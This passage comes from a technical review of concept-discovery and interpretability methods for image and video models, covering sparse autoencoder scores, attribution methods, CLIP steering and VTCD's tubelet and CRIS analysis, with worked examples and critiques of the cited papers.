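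In their main experiment, Chiaburu and colleagues used the SAEs from their comparison of L1, TopK and matching pursuit. They applied them to three image models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT) and three datasets (bird photographs, 100 ImageNet classes and the everyday objects of Caltech 101). For each of the 27 combinations of SAE type, model and dataset, they averaged the Autointerpretability Score over about 200 units that fired often enough and had the highest average activation. They also computed an average Monosemanticity Score.

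| SAE type | Share of active units | Autointerpretability Score | Monosemanticity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 50% | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.003 to 0.106 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.002 to 0.058 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.0004 to 0.015 |

Across the 27 averages, the two scores did not correlate with each other, and neither correlated strongly with reconstruction, sparsity or the other standard measures. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score of this kind is enough to show that an SAE is interpretable.

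The conclusion is sensible, but part of the disagreement may come from the formula for the Monosemanticity Score. Their version divides by the number of image pairs, as printed in the original paper, so a unit that rarely fires scores near zero whatever it represents. The results are consistent with this. For all nine combinations of model and dataset, the score was highest with the L1 penalty, lower with TopK and lowest with matching pursuit, and the number of active units followed the same order. Recomputing the score by dividing by the total weight instead would show how much disagreement remains.

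Similar caution applies to the poor result for TopK, because about 2,460 units (20 per cent of 12,288) were active for each patch, while many SAEs use a few dozen.

SAE units did have an advantage over the model's own coordinates. In the final layer of DINOv2, on the bird photographs, the average Autointerpretability Score was 0.35 for SAE units and 0.28 for the original coordinates. The Monosemanticity Score was lower for SAE units (0.050) than for the original coordinates (0.060), but the divisor may explain this too, because the original coordinates are almost never exactly zero.

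The Autointerpretability Score can also be low for a unit with a simple meaning, because the captions may leave out what the unit responds to, such as a fine texture or a position in the image. Testing on top images and random ones also leaves out most of the middle of the unit's activation range, where a second meaning would be easiest to find.

### Matching units to people's labels

With human labels, researchers can test units without relying on another model's captions or similarity scores. Klotz and colleagues (June 2026) used bird photographs from the CUB collection, for which annotators had recorded attributes such as wing colour and belly pattern. They also used everyday scenes from COCO, which have object labels. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 units, on whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. They counted a unit as firing on an image if its value was above zero,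 then compared the images on which each unit fired with the images that had a given attribute.

Because of feature splitting, several units may share one attribute, so they allowed a small group of units to match it together. Suppose an attribute is present in images 1 to 4 out of 8:

| Unit | Fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
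| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The matching algorithm picks A first because it has the highest F1. It then removes images 1 and 2 from the target and finds the unit that best matches the remaining images, 3 and 4. B scores 0.80 on these and joins the group. A unit C that fires on images 1, 2 and 6 has the same F1 as B on its own, but scores 0 on the remaining images because A already covers the target images it fires on. The algorithm stops when adding another unit would not raise the group's F1, or when the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

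The algorithm combines units with OR, so the group fires if any of its units does. The paper's formula for the final score uses AND, but this is almost certainly a misprint. No image activates both A and B, so AND would give this good match a score of 0.

F1 also needs a baseline. A unit that fires on all eight images has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, the same as A's. A larger dictionary also has more units that could match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score that an untrained SAE of the same size gets with the same matching procedure.

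In their experiments, groups of units matched the labels better than single units did for every type of SAE. The best groups came from a version of the algorithm that weights precision more heavily than recall when picking each unit, since other units can cover what the first one misses. Even so, all the SAEs matched the labels much less well than linear classifiers trained on them, so the model's vectors contain more information about the attributes than the matched units recover.

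### Changing one attribute at a time

A unit can match a concept by accident. If most birds with striped bellies in the photographs sit on reeds, a unit that detects reeds will match "striped belly" quite well. Klotz and colleagues tested for this with pairs of images that differ in a single attribute.

For the first set, synCUB, the researchers gave an image generator a photograph of a bird and a second picture showing the desired attribute. The generator changed only that attribute, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, and kept the pose and background. For the second set, synCOCO, the generator removed every instance of one kind of object from a scene. A classifier checked the edits, and the researchers sorted out the failures by hand.

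Their TAPAScore (Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score) measures whether the matched units respond to the edit:

TAPAScore = average change in the units for the added attribute − average change in the units for the removed attribute

A group of units counts as 1 if any of them fires and 0 if none does. Suppose an edit changes a bird's belly from solid to striped. If the units for "striped" switch on (a change of +1) and the units for "solid" switch off (−1), this pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum. A unit for reeds fires both before and after the edit, so it contributes nothing. synCOCO only removes objects, so its maximum is 1 and its scores aren't comparable with synCUB's.

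The score doesn't measure how strongly a unit fires. If an edit lowers a unit's value from 0.9 to 0.1, the unit still counts as active and the score doesn't change.

With CLIP, the trade-off between matching labels and responding to edits in larger dictionaries varied by type of SAE. On the bird photographs, TopK matched the labels better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 units, but its response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, all four types matched the labels better up to about 512 to 1,024 units and then mostly levelled off. Beyond that size, the response to edits declined for TopK and BatchTopK, while JumpReLU's declined only at 4,096 units. Matryoshka SAEs responded best at 2,048 units, but their scores were lower overall.

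Across all the SAEs, better match scores correlated with better responses on the bird images. On COCO, the correlation was close to zero for groups of units and negative for single units. So the match score alone isn't enough to tell whether an SAE has learned an attribute or something that often occurs with it.

### Comparing scores with a random baseline

An untrained SAE has random weights and hasn't learned any concepts, so a useful score should rate it lower than a trained one. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations, using CLIP and both collections of photographs. Their matching scores were clearly lower for both controls, and TAPAScore fell to almost zero.

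The average Monosemanticity Score hardly changed. On the bird photographs, this may be because any two bird images are fairly similar, whichever unit selected them, but the score was no better on COCO. Another score, which measures how well an SAE's codes keep similar images close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Random projections often preserve distances well, so this score can be high even if no unit means anything.

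These results don't quite contradict those of Pach and colleagues, who mainly compared SAE units with the model's original neurons. Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over a whole SAE, although it wasn't designed for that. The score may still help pick out clear units within one dictionary. But without an untrained SAE as a control, a high average could come from the choice of images or from sparsity alone.

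### Concepts without a label

Scores based on labels can only cover concepts that annotators recorded. COCO's labels list objects, so they omit motion blur, lighting and the area around an animal, all of which Fel and colleagues found among DINOv2's features. If annotators overlooked an attribute in some images, a unit that correctly detects it there gets a lower precision score. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that poor annotations also make TAPAScore unreliable, because it depends on the matched units.

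The match score is an average over attributes, not over units, which makes the gap larger than it may seem. CUB has 312 attributes, and with at most three units for each, no more than 936 units can affect the score. In a dictionary of 4,096 units, at least 3,160 have no effect. The score would be the same whether those units were noise or represented concepts that nobody has labelled. A preference for moderately sized dictionaries may therefore partly reflect the number of labels.

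Descriptions can cover some of these units. If an unmatched unit is described as "blurred background" and the description predicts its activations on new images, including moderate activations, the unit has a meaning that the labels missed. Researchers could then use an image generator to blur and sharpen the backgrounds of new photographs and test whether the unit responds.

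## Testing whether the model uses a concept

A concept can have a clear name and a high interpretability score and still have no effect on the model's answer. Discovery methods look for atoms that rebuild the activations, as in *A* ≈ *ZD*, and that formula doesn't involve the output. In 2023, Fel and colleagues gave the example of a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn. Rebuilding its activations may require a "grass" concept, but the network may not need it to recognise the dog.

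Showing that a model uses a concept takes a separate experiment. TAPAScore edits the image and checks whether the units respond, while the experiments in this section mostly edit the activations and check whether the model's output changes.

### Scoring importance

Researchers rebuild an activation from its code *z* and run the rest of the network on the result. They can then measure how the output depends on each entry of the code. There are three common approaches:

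- Gradient scores measure how fast the output rises when *z*ᵢ increases by a tiny amount. ACE uses the TCAV score, which is the share of images for which this gradient is positive.
- Removal, also called occlusion, sets *z*ᵢ to zero and measures how far the output falls.
- Variance-based sampling multiplies every entry of the code by a random number between 0 and 1 and repeats this many times. The score, called a Sobol index, is the share of the output's variance that remains on average when all the other multipliers are fixed. CRAFT uses this score, which includes the concept's interactions with other concepts.

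The simplest case is a network whose only remaining step is a linear classifier with class weights *w*. Since the activation is a sum of atoms, the class score is

score = *z*₁(*d*₁·*w*) + *z*₂(*d*₂·*w*) + … + bias

and each concept contributes *z*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ·*w*). Suppose the weights for "St Bernard" are (4, 3), the bias is zero, and the photograph contains three concepts, including the small barrel on the dog's collar:

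| Concept | Atom *d* | Code *z* | Gradient *d*·*w* | Contribution *z*(*d*·*w*) | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| Barrel | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Grass has the largest code but contributes nothing to the class score, because its atom is perpendicular to the class weights. Ranking by gradient puts the barrel first, because the gradient doesn't reflect how little of the barrel is present. Removing a concept changes the class score by exactly that concept's contribution.

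In this linear case, a concept's Sobol index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions, so for fur it is 4 / 4.25. Squaring removes the sign, so a concept that lowered the score by 2 would get the same index as one that raised it by 2.

The TCAV score, the share of images with a positive gradient, is even less informative here. The gradient is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

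### When the scores agree

Fel and colleagues proved that four scores rank concepts in the best possible order when the rest of the network is linear, as it is after the penultimate layer of many classifiers. The four are removal, the gradient multiplied by the code, integrated gradients and RISE. Integrated gradients averages the gradient while the code grows from zero to its full value. RISE averages the output over random masks that leave the concept fully present. In the linear case, each score is either proportional to the concept's contribution or equal to a constant plus half that contribution, so all four give the same order.

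A second theorem applies when researchers remove many random groups of concepts, all of the same size. For the same four methods, the correlation between the drop in output and the sum of the group's importance scores is exactly 1.

Neither the plain gradient nor SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the code, has this guarantee. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradient, fails because a constant gradient gives every concept a score of zero.

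The theorems take the dictionary as given, so they would also hold for random atoms. They also require linearity. In a vision transformer whose classifier uses only the CLS token, the class score is linear in that token after the final normalisation. Patch tokens in earlier layers affect the score only through attention and further nonlinear steps, so the four methods can disagree about them. In experiments on ResNet50, a convolutional network, importance scores became more faithful towards the last layers.

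Importance can also differ between images of the same class, which an average over the class would hide. Fel and colleagues recorded which concept contributed most to the classification of each image that ResNet50 labelled a lemon. Peel texture contributed most in about 90 per cent of the images, and it also explained why the network mistook an orange for a lemon. When the most important concept was piles of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40 per cent of the time.

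### Attribution curves

An attribution curve shows how the output changes as researchers remove concepts one after another. If they start with the most important concept, a good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. If they start with the least important, the output should stay high for as long as possible. For the St Bernard, the curves are:

| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | All three | Area |
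|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur, barrel, grass (by contribution) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Barrel, fur, grass (by gradient) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Grass, barrel, fur (least important first) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 5.75 |

Researchers can also start from an empty code and add concepts, the most important first. This passes through the same sets of concepts as removing the least important first, so it produces the same curve in reverse. (Fel and colleagues' text describes adding concepts in increasing order of importance. That would only retrace the first deletion curve, so they almost certainly meant the opposite.)

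Removing concepts may produce an activation that no real image would, and the problem gets worse as researchers remove more of them. For example, they might remove "dog's face" from the activation of a dog photograph but leave the ears, fur and lead. With NMF, removing every concept leaves a vector of zeros. K-means reaches that point after one removal, because each item has only one concept. An SAE with an average activation built into its decoder ends at that average, which is less extreme but still doesn't match any particular image.

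Even a complete reconstruction can differ from the activations a model normally produces. Fel and colleagues scored how far rebuilt activations lay from the nearest real ones. In EfficientNetV2, the scores were 2.44 for PCA, 1.98 for NMF and 1.76 for k-means. PCA can produce negative values in a layer where ReLU makes them impossible.

If accuracy falls after a concept is removed, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may handle unusual inputs badly. Comparing several removals of the same size helps to separate these explanations, as does removing random sets of concepts. Researchers use a similar control in video models, where they remove random sets of attention heads. The comparison concepts have to be active in the image, because most entries of a sparse code are already zero and setting those to zero changes nothing.

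### Editing one feature in a patch

Stevens and colleagues edit SAE features more carefully. They encode a patch token, rebuild it, and record the reconstruction error, which is the part of the token that the SAE missed. They then change one entry of the code, rebuild the token, and add the error back. Finally, they run the rest of the model and compare its output with the original.

In the earlier SAE example, the patch (0.8, 0.3) had a code of 0.7 for fur and 0.2 for grass, which left an error of (0.1, 0.1). Setting grass to zero gives (0.7, 0), and adding the error gives (0.8, 0.1). This moves the token by 0.2 along the grass atom and leaves fur unchanged. Without the error, fur would also fall from 0.8 to 0.7, and it would be unclear which change had affected the output. However, some grass remains after the edit because the sparsity penalty made the SAE's code for grass too low.

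Stevens and colleagues used this procedure for the blue jay and beach edits described earlier. For the beach, they suppressed the sand unit in every patch, then ran the model's final layer and a classifier that labels each patch. Labels in the rest of the scene stayed stable, which they take as evidence that the features are nearly independent. This evidence is weaker than it seems if suppression means setting the unit to zero, because the edit then leaves patches without sand unchanged, and only attention in the final layer could affect their labels.

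Stevens and colleagues report no comparison with other active units. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, provides averages and controls, though for a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft. Sharma chose eight SAE features for parts such as landing gear and cabin windows. For each feature, the experiments used the 50 patches where it was strongest, and either blurred the image there or suppressed the feature inside the network:

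| Intervention | Drop in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the 3 by 3 patches around the feature | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 by 3 area | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature at all 49 locations | 0.10 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature at all 49 locations | 0.00 | 0% |

The last two rows are relative to an SAE reconstruction with nothing suppressed, so they don't include the damage done by the reconstruction itself.

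Blurring the areas that a feature marked impaired the classifier, but suppressing the feature itself had little effect. Sharma attributes this difference to the evidence being spread over several features and locations. Blurring removes all the features in nine patches at once, while suppression removes one feature and leaves any near-duplicates active.

This result may not generalize. Sharma picked the eight features by hand, and the classifier was probably so confident on these images that a small loss of evidence could not change its answer. The random features were probably inactive in most cases, which would make them a weak control. Still, the experiment shows that a heat map can be misleading evidence that a model uses a feature.

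### Steering CLIP

Steering means setting a feature to a chosen value, often a very high one, to see how the output changes. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues did this for thousands of features in CLIP ViT-B/32. They set one feature to the same value in every patch of an image and compared CLIP's probabilities for about 5,000 words before and after.

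Their steerability score adds up the squared changes in each word's probability and averages the sum over images. A feature that moves all the probability to one previously unlikely word scores about 1. A feature that spreads it evenly over ten such words scores 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, which was their threshold for calling a feature steerable.

In layer 11, 1,322 (11 per cent) of the 12,000 features they tested passed the threshold. About 100 moved practically all the probability to a single word, including one for "dragon". For comparison, they also steered the model's own neurons. They could reach about 550 words with a quarter of the features, compared with about 50 with a quarter of the neurons.

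The features' advantage seems to come from their greater number rather than from better directions. The quarter of the layer tested is 192 neurons if these are the coordinates of the residual stream, or 768 if they are hidden units of the feed-forward step. Either way, the neurons reached more words per unit tested than the features did. Joseph and colleagues report that similar shares of neurons and features are steerable, 10 to 15 per cent.

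A high score is also weak evidence that the words are related. A feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally can score as well as one that promotes two breeds of dog.

The strength of the edit is a more serious limitation. Joseph and colleagues raised each feature to 150, beyond which the output stopped changing. Layer 11 appears to be the last layer, since they number layers from 0. CLIP then rescales the token before comparing it with words, so a huge multiple of one atom outweighs everything else from the image. At this strength, the test probably measures which words the atom resembles. It doesn't show that CLIP relies on the feature at ordinary values.

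Suppressing a feature gives better evidence that the model uses it. CLIP may classify a photograph as a tiger because someone has written "tiger" on it. Joseph and colleagues suppressed features that respond to writing, which defended against this attack better than earlier methods. They also improved gender classification of celebrity photographs by suppressing features for blond hair, which suggests that CLIP had been using hair colour as a shortcut. Suppression worked best in the middle layers.

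*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses SAEs to steer CLIP's CLS token without labels and reports higher accuracy on three datasets, including with the larger ViT-L/14. However, the SAE is trained separately for each dataset, so the improvement may come from adapting to that dataset's images as a whole, and it doesn't show that CLIP had been using a particular concept.

### Turning an edit back into a picture

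Editing a feature may change a model's prediction from one bird to another without showing whether the feature represents the tail's colour, its shape or the bird's pose. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by turning the edited activations back into an image. The method strengthens or weakens an SAE feature in the patches that account for at least 80 per cent of its activation, runs the model's last layer, and passes the resulting patch tokens to a decoder that produces the image. In one case, the images that most activated a feature could be explained by pale tails, flight or a particular pose. Strengthening it turned the tail white, which suggested that the feature represents tail colour.

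They tested whether these pictures help to explain features in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and SigLIP 2. For each of 1,000 features, they chose five pairs of images that the model represented similarly but that activated the feature very differently. A GPT-5.6 model then had to pick the image with the higher activation, where guessing would be right half the time. These are the percentages for DINOv3:

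| Evidence available | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and edited pictures | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding the edited pictures to the other images improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 1.8 percentage points. Ordinary images with low activations helped much more and are much easier to collect.

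Gu and colleagues then edited features of the CLS token. The decoder can't use that token, so they traced each CLS feature back to the patch features that influenced it most and moved the patches along a weighted mix of those features' atoms. As a control, they moved the same patches by the same total amount along the full gradient of the CLS feature. They then encoded the resulting pictures again to see whether the intended feature had changed.

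The gradient worked only for very small edits, and larger ones made the pictures incoherent. The mix of atoms worked for edits several times larger and, with more than 32 patch features, changed the target more selectively. So an SAE's atoms can be safer directions for editing than the raw gradient, perhaps because they stay closer to activations that real images produce.

When the pictures went back through the model, the intended CLS feature moved in the right direction 87 per cent of the time, but a single patch feature did so only 64 per cent. Some of the failures may come from the decoder rather than the SAE. The decoder may also fill in details that usually accompany a feature, so the picture doesn't reflect the model alone. Even a perfect picture would show only what a feature represents, not whether the model's predictions depend on it.

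### Linking concepts across layers

All these tests connect a concept to the final output. One can also test whether an early concept in the network, such as "wheel", helps to produce a later one, such as "wheel on the road". *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) builds a graph of such links for one class at a time.

They start at the last layer and cluster each image's activations into regions, then divide each region further using the activations of the layer below, and so on down. Next they run each region through the network on its own, with the rest of the image set to zero, and use k-means to group similar regions from all the images. The clusters at each layer are the concepts, and the links between them come from a version of TCAV:

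1. As in TCAV, use a linear classifier to find a direction *v* for the early concept, here by separating the concept's regions from random images.
2. For each region of a later concept, measure the distance between its activation at the later layer and that concept's centroid.
3. Compute whether a tiny step along *v* in the early layer would shorten this distance.
4. Use the share of regions for which it would as the strength of the link.

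If 45 of 50 "wheel on the road" regions would move closer to their centroid, the link from "wheel" has a strength of 0.9. The printed formula lacks a minus sign, so as written it counts the regions that would move further away. A statistical test removes links that depend on which random images the classifier was given.

Kowal and colleagues checked the concepts for 50 ImageNet classes by suppressing one concept at each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions in all four networks, two of which were transformers. They checked the links by averaging the strengths along all paths from a concept to the class. Concepts with stronger paths tended to produce higher class scores when the network was given only their regions. Some of this correlation may reflect depth, since regions in later layers are larger and links there tend to be stronger.

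The graphs had the most concepts, around 20, at 30 to 40 per cent of a network's depth. By the last layer, only about two remained, typically the object and its background. In one case, a ResNet50 mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw. The wheel and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, but from the second of the four layers onwards, the folding hood and the background were closest to rickshaw concepts.

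These links use the network's own gradients, so unlike a count of which concepts occur together, they show that a small change in one direction would affect a later activation. But the score counts only the sign of the effect, so a tiny influence that is always positive gets the maximum strength. The score also doesn't show whether attention or the feed-forward steps carry the influence. To confirm a link, researchers would have to remove the early concept and check that the later one weakens more than when they remove another active concept of the same size.

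*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) uses a simpler method without gradients. It runs k-means separately on several layers and describes each image by the clusters it falls into. An image in cluster 2 of the first layer, cluster 5 of the next and cluster 1 of the last has the path 2→5→1.

Training a separate classifier to predict a model's answer from the path alone shows how well paths reflect the model's decisions. For a convolutional network that recognises five hair types, the classifier correctly predicted 71 per cent of the answers from the final layer's clusters. Adding the earlier layers raised this to 81 per cent, and using 15 final clusters instead of five raised it to about 90 per cent.

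They also applied the method to a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet, using 20 clusters in each of three layers and 100 at the output. This gives 800,000 possible paths, of which 28,712 occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47 per cent of the images. They report no prediction accuracy for this model, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't apply to vision transformers.

The paths can reveal what a network has learned. In one test, Kroeger and Bindschaedler put a red square on most cat pictures and a blue one on most dog pictures, then trained a small convolutional network on them. One path contained 4,578 images, and all but two had a blue square. Almost all the images in another had a red square. When they randomised the colours, the network's accuracy fell from 96.5 to 54 per cent, which shows that it relied on colour. The paths alone could not show this, because they would look much the same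 if the network had represented colour clearly at every layer but not used it to classify the images.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the paths as statistical correlation, not causal evidence. Two clusters can follow each other because the first helps produce the second, or because both respond to the same thing in the image. The second explanation is always possible in a transformer, because the residual stream carries information forward from early layers whether or not any later step uses it.

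## Clustering space-time regions in video transformers

Most methods that group image regions must first segment the image. Segmenting video is harder because there are far more possible regions, and a useful one has to follow an object as it moves. In *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended ACE to video by replacing superpixels with supervoxels, which are connected regions in space and time. They clustered the supervoxels within each of ten action classes and ranked the clusters by TCAV score. The ranking was hardly better than chance, since removing the top five concepts lowered one network's accuracy from 75.6 to 24.4 per cent, while removing five random ones lowered it to 28.1.

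Those networks were convolutional. In 2024, Kowal and colleagues introduced Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), the first method of this kind for video transformers. VTCD forms its regions from the model's activations, so the boundaries depend on what a layer represents rather than on colour.

They applied it to four models. Two were versions of VideoMAE, one trained only to fill in masked video and the other also trained on action labels. The third, InternVideo, learned to match videos with text. The fourth, TCOW, tracks objects that disappear behind or inside other things. Van Hoorick, Tokmakov and colleagues (2023) built it from TimeSformer in *Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* and trained it on computer-generated scenes. The other videos came from Something-Something-v2, which has 220,847 clips of people handling objects, with labels such as "dropping something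 into something".

### Cutting a video into tubelets

VTCD takes 30 randomly chosen videos and records the keys of every attention head in every layer. A model the size of ViT-Base has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total, and VTCD analyses each one separately because heads in the same layer can represent different things. In layer 5 of TCOW, for example, one head's concepts highlighted falling objects and another's marked positions in the frame. For a 16-frame clip, each head of VideoMAE has 1,568 keys, arranged in a grid of 8 time steps by 14 × 14 spatial positions, and each key is a vector of 64 numbers.

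An algorithm called SLIC then divides this grid into about 12 connected regions, or tubelets. SLIC is a version of k-means that also takes position into account. It starts with evenly spaced centres and assigns each token to the nearby centre with the smallest value of

distance² = (difference in keys)² + *m*² × (distance in space and time / *S*)²

Here *S* is the spacing between the starting centres, and *m* is a setting called compactness. SLIC then recomputes the centres and repeats the assignment. Finally, it merges stray fragments into their neighbours so every tubelet is in one piece.

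Suppose a token shows a ball that has rolled across a table. The centre of the ball's tubelet is now further away than the centre of a tubelet for the table:

| Centre | Difference in keys | Distance / *S* | Distance² if *m* = 0.1 | Distance² if *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.65 |
| Table | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.090 | 0.13 |

With a compactness of 0.1, the token joins the ball and the tubelet follows the ball as it moves, whereas at 1 the token joins the table and the tubelets become almost fixed blocks. Depending on the compactness, the same activations can therefore give a concept that tracks an object or one that marks a place.

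Kowal and colleagues tuned this setting for each model on separate videos. They chose 0.01 for TCOW, 0.1 for both versions of VideoMAE and 0.15 for InternVideo. They list having to set it by hand as a limitation.

### From tubelets to concepts

VTCD averages the keys in each tubelet into one vector of 64 numbers. Thirty videos with 12 tubelets each give at most 360 vectors per head, or about 52,000 for the whole model. Convex NMF, which accepts negative numbers, then groups each head's tubelets across the videos. The elbow method, applied to the silhouette score, sets the number of groups. Each group is a concept, and its tubelets form a mask that researchers can lay over the videos.

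Since a tubelet has to be connected, two hands at opposite sides of the frame can't share one, though they can be separate tubelets of the same concept. Properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or a shaking camera, are a bigger problem because they affect every tubelet and have no boundary for SLIC to find. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that VTCD has difficulty with concepts that are not confined to one area.

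The small sample is another limit. Thirty clips are enough to find hands when almost every clip in the collection shows them, but they may include no examples of a rarer concept.

### Scoring importance with thousands of random masks

Masking the tokens of a single concept has little effect on a transformer's output, because other heads often contain much the same information. Kowal and colleagues therefore developed Concept Randomized Importance Sampling (CRIS), which masks a large share of the concepts at once, across all layers and heads. It does this for *K* random sets of concepts and gives concept *i* the score

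*s*ᵢ = (1/*K*) × sum over all sets *k* that contain *i* of (*P* − *P*ₖ)

*P* is the model's performance without masks, and *P*ₖ is its performance with set *k* masked. Most models were tested with 4,000 random sets, but TCOW was tested with 8,000 because its scores took longer to settle.

In a simple example, concepts A and B both follow a person's hand, and concept C marks a corner of the background. The model is right 80 per cent of the time if it has either A or B, and 20 per cent if it has neither.

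| Masked concepts | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of A, B and C | 80 | 0 |
| A and B | 20 | 60 |
| A and C | 80 | 0 |
| B and C | 80 | 0 |

Masking one concept at a time makes all three look useless. If the random sets are the three pairs, A and B each score 60/3 = 20 and C scores 0.

In the main text, CRIS measures performance by accuracy or mask overlap, but according to the appendix, the rankings used each model's training loss. Loss rises as a model gets worse, so an implementation that uses it has to reverse the subtraction. Also, if the mask sets only the keys to zero, it doesn't hide those patches, because a zero key has a score of zero with every query, which the softmax turns into a positive weight.

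### Do the tubelets and the scores work?

Kowal and colleagues tested the method with attribution curves. As a baseline, they replaced the tubelets with random crops of the video and scored concepts by masking them one at a time. They then gave the baseline CRIS scores as well, to separate the effect of the regions from that of the scoring. The table gives the area under each curve:

| Method | TCOW, most important first | TCOW, least important first | VideoMAE, most important first | VideoMAE, least important first |
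|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, single masking | 0.174 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Crops, CRIS | 0.166 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| Tubelets, CRIS (VTCD) | 0.102 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.625 |

VTCD was best in all four columns, with the smallest areas when the most important concepts were removed first and the largest when the least important were. CRIS accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the last column, so it is good at identifying concepts that VideoMAE doesn't need. The tubelets helped more with finding the concepts that both models need most. Ranking concepts by integrated gradients worked about as well as CRIS on TCOW but much worse on VideoMAE.

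VideoMAE's accuracy rose as they removed up to 70 per cent of its concepts, starting with the least important. They attribute this to the removed concepts being irrelevant to the action. However, they scored concepts for one action class at a time, so a concept that supports a competing class will look unimportant or harmful. If all the test clips show the target action, a model that always predicts that action scores 100 per cent.

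The same caveat applies to the best-known application of VTCD, which removes whole attention heads. Kowal and colleagues chose six actions in which something spills, such as "pouring something into something until it overflows". They ranked VideoMAE's heads with CRIS on training clips and measured accuracy on other clips:

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the six classes | Reported computation (GFLOPs) |
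|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 180.5 |
| 33% | 41.4% | 121.5 |
| 50% | 37.8% | 91.1 |

Removing a third of the heads raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Kowal and colleagues don't report how well the smaller model recognises the other classes, so it may simply predict spills more often.

The savings in computation also look too large. They are almost exactly proportional to the number of heads removed, but removing heads does not reduce the computation in the feed-forward steps. With 1,568 tokens, attention accounts for only about half of VideoMAE's operations. Removing a third of the heads should therefore leave about 151 GFLOPs (billion operations), and removing half about 136.

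There is better evidence that some heads are dispensable. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, applied a similar random procedure to four larger video models with 384 heads each. In each of 3,000 trials, they removed a random quarter of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then trained a new linear classifier on what remained. They ranked heads by their effect on one task, recognising ten actions, and tested the ranking on three others: recognising activities with different instruments, telling left from right, and judging whether an action succeeded. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they removed the lowest-ranked quarter:

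| Model | Actions | Instruments | Direction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | +3.9 | +0.8 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE | +6.1 | −5.2 | +2.5 | +2.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | +12.9 | 0.0 | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE V2 | +8.6 | 0.0 | +8.9 | +3.2 |

All four tasks had equal numbers of clips per class, so a bias towards one answer can't explain the gains. The gains for actions are probably inflated, because the ranking used accuracy on the same test clips. The ranking didn't use direction or success, and accuracy on both rose in every model. Each of those tests had only 280 clips, so a gain of 2 points is about six clips, which makes the consistency of the gains more convincing than the size of any one of them.

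Yang and colleagues also found a weakness in scoring heads one by one, even when the scores come from random sets. In V-JEPA, removing the top-ranked quarter of heads lowered accuracy on the action task by 34.3 points. Removing the quarter whose attention covered the shortest distances lowered it by 43.6 points, although many of those heads had unremarkable scores.

Random masking rarely removes every head in a group whose members can replace each other. If each trial removes a quarter of the heads, four particular heads disappear together in only about 0.4 per cent of trials. CRIS masks a larger share, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A low score therefore means that the model can do without a concept while most of the others remain, but not that it can do without a whole group of low-scoring concepts at once.

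### What VTCD found in early, middle and late layers

In the early layers of all four models, the concepts mostly marked positions. They divided the video into connected blocks that stayed in the same place whatever the clip showed. One of TCOW's three most important concepts, from layer 3, covered the top left of the frame, and one of VideoMAE's covered the centre.

Part of this may come from the method, since SLIC produces blocks whenever the keys hardly differ. But blocks from the same place in different videos would probably not be grouped together unless the keys contained information about position. This is unsurprising in early layers, given the position embeddings, and an untrained transformer would probably have position concepts too. The more informative result is that the trained models depend on them. On average, the concepts in layer 3 were by far the most important in TCOW.

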